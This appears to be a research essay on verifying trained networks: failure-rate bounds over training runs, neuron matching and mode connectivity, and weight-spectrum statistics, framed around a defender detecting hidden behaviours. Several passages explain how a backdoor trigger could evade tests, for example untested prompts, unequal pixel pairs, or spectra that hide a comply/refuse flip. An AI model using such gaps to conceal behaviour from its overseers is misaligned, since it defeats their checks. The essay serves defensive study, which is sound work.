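Fraser and colleagues used five seeds in their experiments. If all five runs were clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 45%. A developer would need 2,995 clean runs to bring that bound below one in a thousand.

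*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes certifying fine-tuning recipes with this kind of bound, using a more general formula that allows for some failures. To show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most 10% of the time, a publisher needs 22 clean runs, or 59 runs with no more than two failures. A good recipe can still miss this standard by chance. To have an 80% chance of meeting it, a recipe with a true failure rate of 1% needs 22 runs, and one with a rate of 5% needs 128. The publisher has to fix the number of runs in advance and, as with any such bound, count the runs that went badly.

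### When the runs are not independent

The bound is too optimistic if the runs share something that can make them succeed or fail together. The most likely example is a pretrained model. Suppose one pretraining run in five produces a model whose fine-tuned copies all fail, and the other four produce models whose copies never fail. A developer who pretrains once and fine-tunes 50 times has an 80% chance of seeing no failures. If the 50 runs were independent, with the same overall failure rate of 20%, the chance would be about one in 70,000.

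If pretraining alone determines whether a model fails, 50 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model provide only as much evidence as a single run. When none of the copies fails, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 95% instead of 6%. More generally, let Q be the failure rate among copies of a particular pretrained model, and let q be the average of Q over pretraining runs. The probability that none of n copies fails is the average of (1 − Q)ⁿ over pretraining runs. This is never smaller than (1 − q)ⁿ, so shared pretraining can make it more likely that no copy fails, even at the same overall failure rate.

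In the refusal experiment, the six models from each dataset come from only three pretraining runs. If all six passed some test, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate, but for a failure that arises in pretraining the bound is 63%. Combining all 75 pretraining runs would give a bound of 4%, but only on the average rate over the 25 datasets, and one dataset could still have a much higher rate.

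Because of this dependence, 50 clean fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model support a bound of 6% for another fine-tuned copy of that model, but not for a model that the developer pretrains again from scratch. The bound holds only if the fine-tuning runs are otherwise independent.

Tests can also miss the same problem in every run. A run counts as clean if the developer's tests find nothing wrong, so a clean run can still have produced a bad network. If the tests have an independent one-in-two chance of catching each bad network, 50 clean runs bound the failure rate at about 12%, twice the bound that perfect tests would give. But if every network is tested on the same prompts, and none of those prompts contains the trigger for a hidden behaviour, all the runs will look clean however many networks have the behaviour, and training more networks will not lower the bound.

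## Whether separately trained networks match once their neurons are reordered

Behavioural tests compare two networks only on the inputs someone thought to try. Comparing their weights might reveal more, but only after matching up their neurons, because each training run puts them in a different order. If the weights then matched closely enough, a defender could apply findings about one network to the other.

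### A barrier between identical networks

The usual test mixes the weights of two networks and measures the loss of the mixture. For networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all λ between 0 and 1, of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)].

The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the networks. The bracket is the weighted average of the networks' own losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, or are linearly connected for short.

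Two networks can have a large barrier between them even if they compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute |x| as r(x) + r(−x), where r is ReLU. Its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are (1, 1). Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) without changing the function. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the data are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, each version has a mean squared error of 0 and the midpoint has an error of 1, so the barrier is 1.

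A path with bends can avoid this barrier if the network has a spare neuron, one with an outgoing weight of zero. The spare neuron can copy the first neuron's incoming weight without affecting the output, and the outgoing weight can then move gradually from the first neuron to the spare. The first neuron can then replace the second in the same way, and the second can replace the spare. This swaps the two neurons without changing the output at any point. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved a general version in 2021. As *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, adding one neuron to each layer of a minimal network connects all its reorderings.

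### From curved paths to a single basin

In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov found curved paths between separately trained networks. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) reports that training and test loss stay roughly constant along these paths. Such a path is weak evidence that the networks are alike, because the researchers search for a curve with low loss and a large network allows many possible curves. A straight line is a stricter test because the two networks determine it completely.

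Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced the straight-line test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They found that runs end up linearly connected if they separate only after sharing their first passes through the data. This fits Kwok and colleagues' later finding that small changes matter most at the start of training.

Networks trained separately, with nothing shared between the runs, usually have a large loss barrier between them. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barrier is due to the order of the neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) states the conjecture as follows: if two networks are wide enough, there is with high probability some reordering of one network's neurons that makes the barrier small. Solutions that seem to lie in separate basins (valleys of the loss) would then be reordered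 versions of solutions in a single basin.

The conjecture is about the solutions that training finds, and it is false for solutions in general. Zhao and colleagues used rescaling to prove that the barrier between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large, even after the best reordering of the last hidden layer. For example, a network with output w₂w₁x and target x fits perfectly with weights (1, 1) and with (100, 0.01), but the midpoint, (50.5, 0.505), outputs 25.5x. Zhao and colleagues suggest that barriers are often low in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions.

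*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) supports the conjecture in one simple case by proving that sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments, which depend on finding a good reordering.

### Matching neurons by their weights

The best-known matching method is weight matching, which Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues introduced in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). It assumes that two neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do similar jobs. For each hidden layer, it looks for the reordering of network B that maximizes

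⟨W_in^A, P W_in^B⟩ + ⟨W_out^A, W_out^B Pᵀ⟩.

Here P is the matrix that reorders the neurons, W_in and W_out are the matrices of weights into and out of the layer, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Maximizing this score is the same as minimizing the distance between the two sets of weights. In the |x| example, the score is −2 + 2 = 0 if the neurons keep their order and 2 + 2 = 4 if they swap, so the method swaps them and the barrier disappears.

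With one hidden layer, finding the best order is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs. A standard algorithm solves it in time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. With more layers the problem becomes much harder, because reordering one layer changes the matching scores in neighbouring layers. Weight matching therefore solves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers.

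Ito and colleagues report that for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the method needed either a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual number of neurons per layer, and so about a thousand times as many weights, or a VGG-16 with four times the usual number of neurons per layer. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that the original result for ResNets also relied on layer normalization. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, the barriers at ordinary widths remained after reordering.

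Part of the barrier arises because averaging imperfectly correlated neurons reduces their variance. If two matched neurons each have variance σ² over inputs and their correlation is ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. When ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 87% of its original value, and ten layers of this shrinkage would leave 24%. Layer normalization restores the scale as the network runs. Batch normalization, which is more common in image classifiers, uses stored averages that no longer fit the merged network.

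Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed a correction called REPAIR in 2022. It runs data through the merged network and rescales each neuron's activations so that their mean and standard deviation match the averages from the two original networks. According to Kiss and colleagues, this extended the results to networks with batch normalization and to networks without any normalization. The repaired network is no longer exactly on the straight line between the two originals, so a low barrier after REPAIR supports a slightly weaker claim than the original conjecture.

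### Transformers need more than reordering

Reordering alone leaves substantial barriers between transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, reduced them by using more of the architecture's symmetries. The most important is rotation of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. RMSNorm, a common normalization step, divides this vector by its typical size, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it to compensate therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Models with layer normalization can use the same symmetry once their weights are rewritten in an equivalent form.

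Theus and colleagues first matched the weights using reorderings and one rotation. In a second step, "learned matching", they adjusted the match by gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the line. They tested six-layer vision transformers, which classify images, and two six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2. The barriers on test data were:

| Model and dataset | No matching | Weight matching | Learned, reordering the stream | Learned, rotating the stream |
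|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 style, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

A zero barrier after learned matching is a property of the two solutions, not an artifact of the search, because every candidate rotation preserves the original network's function. This holds even though learned matching optimizes nearly the same quantity that the barrier measures, and a rotation of a 512-dimensional stream has 130,816 adjustable numbers. The second step also left the order of neurons and attention heads essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation.

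A barrier of 0.41 matters for a language model because it multiplies the perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, by 1.5. In their study of AdamW and Muon, Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure on five text datasets with models of about 30 million weights. Barriers along the straight line ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 between models trained with AdamW and from 0.18 to 0.43 between those trained with Muon. When they allowed the path one bend and trained its position, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. The bend is a full set of weights, so this result is closer to the curved paths of 2018 than to the conjecture.

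A model trained with AdamW can also have a low-loss path to one trained with Muon. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss at points along a bent path between two such models, and it was at most about 0.06 above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. They also proved that the optimizer can matter more in small networks. In one example with two hidden neurons, a zero-loss path connects any two AdamW solutions once their neurons are reordered, and the same is true of any two Muon solutions. But every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution has a loss of at least ½ somewhere. In wide two-layer networks, no such barrier separates the perfect solutions, though each optimizer may still tend to reach a different region of them.

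### How much of the network the runs share

The largest negative result comes from Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. They replaced some or all of a transformer's weights with new random ones, trained only the new weights from three seeds, and then matched the resulting networks. When they replaced only the first attention layer, the networks were reliably linearly connected on every dataset. When they replaced the whole model, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), despite trying many orders of the attention heads.

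This contradicts the other results less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues used the same three text datasets, and the barriers along their straight lines were 0.18 to 0.45. None of the three studies found a straight line with a negligible barrier between language models trained separately from start to finish on text prediction, and all of the models were tiny by current standards.

Failing to find a low barrier doesn't prove that none exists. Tran and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and that there is generally no way to certify that a match is the best possible. They worked out the complete symmetries of one component, attention with rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use. In ordinary attention, the invertible matrix that can pass between the query and key weights has 4,096 degrees of freedom for a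 head with 64 dimensions. Rotary encoding inserts a rotation that depends on the distance between tokens, which leaves only 64 of them. There are therefore far fewer equivalent versions of a network to search.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks called experts, each with a gate that sets how much it contributes. Reordering the experts along with their gates leaves the function unchanged, which gives these models an extra symmetry. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) matched the experts first and then the neurons within each pair of experts. They found linear connectivity in every configuration, including 12-layer models on ImageNet and One Billion Word. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, matching reduced the barrier to about 4–11% of its original size.

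But they inserted new expert layers into an already trained transformer and trained only those layers. The runs shared all their other weights, much as Frankle and colleagues' runs shared their early training, so the result doesn't show whether mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch would match.

### Averages that work without matching

A low loss barrier may not depend on matching neurons. Ito and colleagues averaged wide networks trained from different seeds without reordering their neurons. They rescaled the merged network's output scores before computing the loss, which does not change its predicted labels. For a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width, the loss barrier on CIFAR-10 at the midpoint was 0.09 and accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. For a VGG-11 with 16 times the usual width, the figures were 0.07 and 1.3 points. Weight matching made the averages worse, with accuracy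 drops of 5.1 and 7.0 points respectively, though the results varied considerably between pairs. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did little harm.

Their explanation is that the merged network runs both originals side by side. Let z_A and z_B be the activations of the two networks in some layer, and W_A and W_B the weights that follow. If the merged activations are ½(z_A + z_B), the next layer computes

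½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A).

The last two terms mix the networks. In a very wide layer, each network's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and two networks are unlikely to share them, so these terms nearly vanish. This leaves half the average of the two networks' own signals. The activation function must also act on the two signals almost separately, and Ito and colleagues found that it does in wide networks. After ten layers the combined signal is about a thousand times smaller, so the output needs rescaling. The predictions are then those of an ensemble. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the weights responded to more directions and the averaging stopped working.

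Two networks with quite different internal features could have a low barrier between them simply because they don't interfere with each other, so a low barrier is not conclusive evidence that two networks are alike.

The merged network's activations can distinguish the two cases. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) found that when networks are connected because of a shared start or a good reordering, the merged network's activations in each layer are close to the average of the original networks' activations. In Ito and colleagues' wide networks, the merged network's activations are close to that average multiplied by a factor that halves with each successive layer.

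Some evidence also suggests that matching finds a real correspondence between networks. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths and paired them up. At 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its matched partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards the same partner without matching lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect. At 8 and 4 times the usual width, the gains from matching were 0.12 and 0.05 points. Accuracy peaks near the two ends of the line and falls towards the middle, even though the name BUMP stands for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak".

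The matched partner therefore contains something useful that the first network lacks. This supports a correspondence between the neurons, but it also means that the networks are not copies, since merging two copies would gain nothing.

### Connectivity and shared mechanism

Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues reported in 2022 that fine-tuned language models with a barrier between them generalized in different ways. For example, some models that judged whether one sentence follows from another relied on the words the sentences shared, while others also used sentence structure. The models had started from the same pretrained weights, so fine-tuning alone produced the barriers. In 2023 Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues found that image classifiers without a linear connection between them relied on different attributes of the images.

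*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* describes Lubana and colleagues' theoretical result as a proof that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected. The result has to allow for symmetries, since the two |x| networks work identically despite the barrier between them. If networks with the same mechanism are always connected once symmetries are accounted for, a barrier that remains under every symmetry is a sign that something differs, but a low barrier does not imply that the mechanism is the same.

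Two networks can have zero barrier between them and still compute different functions. In the model with two weights, the barrier is zero between any two points on the line of perfect fits, but on the input (2, −1) the weights (1, 2) output 0 and the weights (101, −48) output 250.

Real networks have similar freedom wherever the data leave some directions unused. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study changes to the weights that preserve a layer's output on the inputs it receives but can alter it on others. For instance, if two pixels are always equal in the training images, a neuron can use either one. Networks whose neurons use different pixels are linearly connected on those images but give different outputs when the two pixels differ. Someone designing a hidden trigger could use such a pair of unequal pixels.

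The result of a barrier test can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss along the path between an AdamW model and a Muon model. They found a small but positive barrier on text like the training data, but on a different dataset, models partway along the path had a lower loss than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

### What one basin would give a defender

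If all networks from one recipe lay in one basin with low barriers throughout, after allowing for symmetries, the trained-weight distribution would be much easier to describe. Averaging weights over seeds without matching neurons makes all neurons in a layer identical, but averaging after matching would give a working network. A defender could study a few networks in detail, match a new one to them neuron by neuron, and focus on the parts that differ. An estimation method with an average-case guarantee would have to handle variation around one typical network, plus relabellings that don't affect behaviour.

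Most experiments so far compare two networks at a time, which doesn't show that a larger group can be aligned at once. If network B matches A after one reordering and C matches A after another, there may still be a barrier between the reordered B and C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls the pairwise property weak connectivity. Strong connectivity requires a single reordering of each network that removes the barriers to all the others, and according to the paper, earlier evidence supported only the weak version. In its own experiments with three networks, barriers fell as width increased, which it describes as the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible. It also found that a single reordering can align two networks at each step of their training, so the correspondence between their neurons does not depend on when training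 stopped.

The matching method may matter here. According to Theus and colleagues, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) argues that matches based on weights carry over from one pair of networks to another better than matches trained to lower the loss between a particular pair. The learned method that gives transformers their lowest barriers is the second kind, although it starts from a weight match.

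A developer could also design networks so that they need no matching. One way is to fix some of the weights at random values that are the same in every run. One neuron can then learn a given feature with smaller trained weights than the others would need, so weight decay pushes every run to assign the feature to that neuron. In Bürgin and colleagues' analysis, this requires fixed weights that are large compared with the trained ones, and inputs that vary in enough directions to tell the neurons apart. But large fixed weights also restrict what the network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the trained part is small enough, a two-layer network stays close to one with random features and cannot approximate certain functions well.

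Even strong connectivity would not show that two networks share the same rare behaviour, because the barrier is a difference in average loss. Suppose one network misbehaves on a fraction q of inputs, adding 20 units of loss each time, and another network never does. The behaviour can add at most 20q to the barrier between them. A barrier that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, which is compatible with q as high as one in 4,000. If q were one in a billion, the behaviour would add at most 0.00000002, far less than the measurement error in any of these experiments. If no test input triggers the behaviour, it adds nothing to the measured barrier.

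## Statistical regularities in trained weight matrices

Barrier tests compare two networks at a time and depend on a good matching of their neurons. Simpler statistics, such as the histogram of a layer's weights and the singular values of its weight matrix, stay the same when the layer's neurons are reordered. A defender can therefore compare them across thousands of networks without matching neurons or running any inputs, but they capture only a small part of the information in a weight matrix.

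### Individual weights

In the 512-neuron network where the letter "a" survived training, Jesus and colleagues also compared each weight's final value with its initial one. Most often, a weight barely changed. Weights that started out large were more likely to change, mostly by growing. This pattern held in networks with more than about 300 neurons per hidden layer.

Training can also leave some of a language model's weights almost untouched. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined models from the PolyPythias suite with 160 million weights. Some tokens are so rare that, between the first step and the last, their rows of weights changed only through weight decay, which scaled them by an overall factor.

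Developers often store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the order of magnitude) and seven for the mantissa (the remaining digits). *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026) reports that the exponents of trained language-model weights carry only about 2.6 bits of information each, while the signs and mantissas are nearly incompressible. Lossless compression therefore needs roughly 10.6 bits per weight instead of 16.

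An untrained network would compress about as well as a trained one, so this saving is not a sign of learned structure. If weights come from a Gaussian distribution, their exponents carry about 2.54 bits of information whatever the spread, because most weights are within a few factors of two of the standard deviation.

Weight matrices can have structure even when their digits look random. Measurements of the digits treat each weight separately, so shuffling all the weights within each matrix would not change the result. It would, however, destroy nearly everything the network had learned, because that depends on how the weights combine.

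### The singular values of a random matrix

A matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches inputs, do depend on how the weights work together. Large random matrices have predictable singular values. If the entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and a finite variance, the singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states formally. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, and entries with standard deviation σ, nearly all the singular values lie between

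σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

For example, take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. LeCun's initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/4,096, so σ√n is 1 and √(m/n) is ½. The singular values of the untrained matrix therefore fill the range from 0.5 to 1.5 and stop sharply at both ends. If the layer had 4,096 outputs, its matrix would be square and the range would be 0 to 2.

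These sharp edges make it possible to detect structure that is not visible in the histogram. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix to this layer that stretches one input direction by a factor of 2, with the change spread evenly over all four million weights. Each weight changes by only a sixteenth of its standard deviation, and the histogram widens by 0.2%. But the largest singular value rises to about 2.3, well above the edge at 1.5.

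### A random bulk with outliers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values of trained weight matrices fit the predictions of random matrix theory and that mainly the largest ones deviate. In networks whose weights barely moved during training, the full set of singular values stayed close to the random prediction. The deviations therefore seem to indicate where a network has learned features from its data.

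In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) extended the analysis to the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices, which help determine what each token attends to, had clear outliers. The attention-output matrices, which process the result of attention, were much closer to the random prediction. They plotted one early and one late layer of Pythia, and the late layer had many more large outliers.

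Staats and colleagues tested whether the outliers carry learned structure by comparing their directions with those in which each layer's inputs vary independently on real text. In one BERT matrix with 768 inputs, outlier directions overlapped with one of these input directions by more than 0.5, where 1 is an exact match and a random direction would reach only about 0.1. Bulk directions overlapped much less. In Pythia, some of this alignment appeared within the first 1,000 training steps.

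Singular values below the lower edge of the random-matrix range can also carry structure, because a random matrix that is far from square has no singular values near zero. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from two types of matrix in Pythia. Removing the smallest tenth harmed the model's predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle of the range.

In BERT, the small singular values became important only through fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the smallest tenth and then fine-tuned the model on yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the values, accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that alignment training may also depend on small singular values, so compressing an aligned model could undo its alignment. However, this experiment tested only question answering.

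A matrix with a random spectrum can still be essential to the network. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier while keeping its first two layers at their random initial values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. They then removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The classifier with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy, while the fully trained one still scored 50%. Training had fitted the later layers to one particular set of random weights, so replacing those weights with statistically similar ones would presumably break the network too.

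Recent work still uses the prediction for random matrices to separate outliers from the bulk of the spectrum. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the outliers as structured, task-relevant directions and the bulk as noise. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the predicted upper edge as the threshold in attention matrices, but calls it approximate. Trained weights are not independent Gaussians, and their spectrum may have no clear edge.

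### Heavy tails as a measure of quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a theory of spectra without a clear edge, beginning with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes a series of phases in which the spectrum of a weight matrix first looks random, then some values separate from the bulk, and in large, well-trained networks the bulk merges into a long tail. In a further phase, called rank collapse, the matrix loses some of its directions.

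In the heavy-tailed phase, the density of the squared singular values λ falls roughly as λ^(−α), so a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, a tenth of the values above any level in the tail are also above ten times that level, compared with one in 100,000 if α is 6.

Martin and Mahoney use the exponent α as a measure of model quality. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that smaller values of α are associated with better generalization. *SETOL* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which α normally lies between 2 and 6, with 2 as a critical value. Computing α requires no training or test data, which would suit a defender who has only the weights.

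*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) calls such measures surprisingly strong predictors of quality for both vision and language models. But researchers disagree about what α measures. Thamm and colleagues found that the largest singular values do not in general follow a power law. A fitting program will return an exponent even when there is no power law, so α may be a rough summary of how far a spectrum extends rather than a property of a real power-law tail.

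Another objection is that trained weights rarely have heavy-tailed distributions, so a heavy-tailed random matrix seems the wrong model. Martin and Mahoney reply that they use such matrices to model the correlations that training creates between weights. In the 2026 paper's probabilistic model, the spectrum is heavy-tailed, although the individual entries need not be. This is possible because each entry is a sum of contributions from many singular values. If the singular vectors point in random directions and no small group of singular values dominates, the entries look Gaussian no matter how heavy the spectrum's tail is.

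The shape of a matrix also affects its spectrum. In the random 1,024-by-4,096 matrix above, the largest squared singular value is nine times the smallest, while in a random square matrix the ratio is far larger. A difference in α between two layers may therefore be partly due to their shapes. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) aims to remove this bias.

Results from language models are mixed. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a language model with 11 billion weights measured α at each checkpoint of preference training and used it to adjust the training and choose between models. This indicates that developers find α useful, but it does not test α's predictions. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) reports an average α of 22.5 for a small language model, with three layers above 70, and interprets such values as a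 possible sign of instability or of too many weights. Those layers could also still be close to random, because the spectrum of a random matrix has a sharp edge, which gives a large fitted exponent.

A lower α does not always indicate a better model when the models come from different families. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports an average α of 4.1 for 177 GPT-2 models and 5.2 for 50 LLaMA-3-8B models, although LLaMA-3-8B is far more capable. At most, α can be used to compare models with the same architecture.

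*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) applies α to networks that learn to generalize and later lose the ability. It concludes that networks with α near or below 2 can still generalize badly, and that some very well-trained models have layers with α far above 2 for reasons nobody fully understands.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) proposes a different indicator of possible overfitting. The method shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which should destroy any correlations between them and leave a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. Any outliers that remain must come from the values of the entries, such as a few extremely large weights. The paper calls these outliers correlation traps and gives examples from a small network trained on handwritten digits.

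### Reading the training recipe from the weights

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers, each with a random combination of settings. They then trained other networks, called "meta-classifiers", to infer those settings from the finished weights, leaving the networks to find the informative statistics. The meta-classifiers identified the dataset, optimizer, activation function and initialization scheme with fairly high accuracy, and only batch size was hard to recover.

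Simple statistics of a network's weights contain much of the information about how it was trained. A linear classifier that used only measures such as the mean, variance and percentiles of each layer did nearly as well as deep meta-classifiers at identifying the dataset, optimizer and activation function. The bias weights of the early layers were especially informative about the optimizer. The deep meta-classifiers also worked on any 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network. The initialization scheme was the easiest setting to recognize from such a small sample, and its traces persisted to the end of training.

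*MLDS* (2021) tested whether classifiers could identify a network's training data from its weights, using 1,000 example networks for each dataset. With five possible datasets, the best classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time. With 100 datasets, its accuracy fell to 46%, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

Some research tries to generate new weights instead of classifying existing ones. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026) argues that this is feasible because trained weights are structured and low-dimensional. It lists symmetries and the uneven density of trained networks in weight space among the difficulties. A good generator would approximate the distribution of trained weights, but it would have learned from a limited number of networks and could easily leave out rare ones.

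Weights can also reveal errors in the documentation of a training run. The PolyPythias suite includes some models with 160 million weights that were supposed to share their data order but start from different initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared early checkpoints and found that these models had started from the same initial weights. The paper also used the set of tokens that training had not yet touched at each checkpoint as a fingerprint of the data order. A similar check confirmed that three of the models with entirely new seeds had different initial weights. A defender could use such methods to test whether a model was trained as its developer describes, if early checkpoints or reference models are available.

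### A subspace shared by many models

Kaushik and colleagues argue that networks with the same architecture converge to a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their training data and initial weights. If this were true of independently trained networks, the distribution of trained weights would be concentrated in far fewer dimensions than there are weights.

Their method stacks the matching weight matrices of many models, subtracts an average, and finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. To test these directions, they project a model's weights onto them and measure how much performance the model loses. With 16 directions per layer, vision transformers that were not used to find the directions averaged 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

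The analysis covers more than 1,200 models, but most of them share an ancestor with many others in the collection:

| Models | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One base model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Listed as fine-tuned from one base model |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Public models, apparently fine-tuned |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 50 | Fine-tuned |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | Fine-tuned |
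| ResNet-50 | 9 | Trained from scratch |
| 3D shape generators | 20 | Trained from scratch |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch, some fine-tuned |

At most 49 of these models, about 4%, started from their own random weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base begin with identical weights. If fine-tuning then changes each model's weights by 1% of their overall size in unrelated directions, any two models' weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Such models would share most of their structure even if models trained independently shared none.

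The Mistral adapters are a somewhat better test, because an adapter contains only the changes made in fine-tuning. It stores them as a product of two small matrices, BA, which the model adds to its frozen weights. But all the adapters modify the same base model, so the result covers only adjustments to one set of weights. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that they analysed the stored pairs of B and A rather than their products, and that many pairs give the same product. On tasks left out of the analysis, the original adapters scored 73.7. Projecting them onto directions from 50 adapters reduced the score to 55.8, but with directions from 450 adapters it was 72.3.

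The evidence from the networks trained from scratch is weaker than it first appears. For each of five ResNet-50 classifiers, Kaushik and colleagues found directions that explained 80% of the variation in the other eight networks and projected the classifier onto them. Average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%. But they treated each filter as a separate vector, so the space of three-by-three filters has only nine dimensions. Many of ResNet-50's filters are a single number, so a shared direction doesn't restrict them at all. Networks can also share filter shapes but connect their filters differently, and these connections largely determine a network's behaviour.

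For the 3D generators, the average distance between the generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087 after projection, with large differences between models. Kaushik and colleagues present their theory as "conditional motivation", not a proof that the subspaces exist. The position paper on generating weights describes the evidence as preliminary.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that independently trained transformers share the same directions. It compared small transformers trained from different seeds, the largest being Pythia with 70 million weights. It found that two seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation of the internal coordinates, so their directions disagree until the right rotation aligns them. It predicts that activation statistics will look universal after alignment, while weight statistics will differ. Singular values are an exception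 because rotating a matrix's inputs or outputs does not change them, so two seeds can have nearly identical spectra without sharing any particular direction.

A defender with hundreds of ordinary fine-tuned copies of one base model could still use a subspace shared by those copies to check whether a new copy has changed in an unusual direction. A change in the usual directions would be weaker evidence that the new copy is harmless, since harmful fine-tuning may use the same directions.

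### What a defender could detect

Weight statistics are much more informative about how a network was trained than about what it does. They can show that a claim about a network's origin is false, and they sometimes give early warning of a failed training run, as they did for the two PolyPythias models whose accuracy collapsed.

Two matrices can agree on every statistic in this section so far that ignores the order of neurons and still produce opposite behaviour. Suppose a model's last layer computes one score for complying with a request and one for refusing it, and the model takes the action with the higher score. Consider these two versions of the layer, with the score for complying in the first row:

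A = [3 0; 0 1] and B = [0 1; 3 0].

For an input (x₁, x₂), A gives the scores (3x₁, x₂) and B gives (x₂, 3x₁). Unless the scores are tied, one model complies exactly when the other refuses. Yet both matrices contain the entries 3, 1, 0 and 0 and have the singular values 3 and 1, so their histograms, spectra and values of α are identical.

Larger matrices leave even more room for such differences. The 1,024-by-4,096 matrix has about 4.2 million weights but only 1,024 singular values, and its singular vectors determine which inputs produce which outputs. Someone could keep the singular values of a random matrix and choose the singular vectors freely, so a perfect Marchenko–Pastur spectrum does not prove that the weights are independent, which the guarantee for cumulant propagation assumes.

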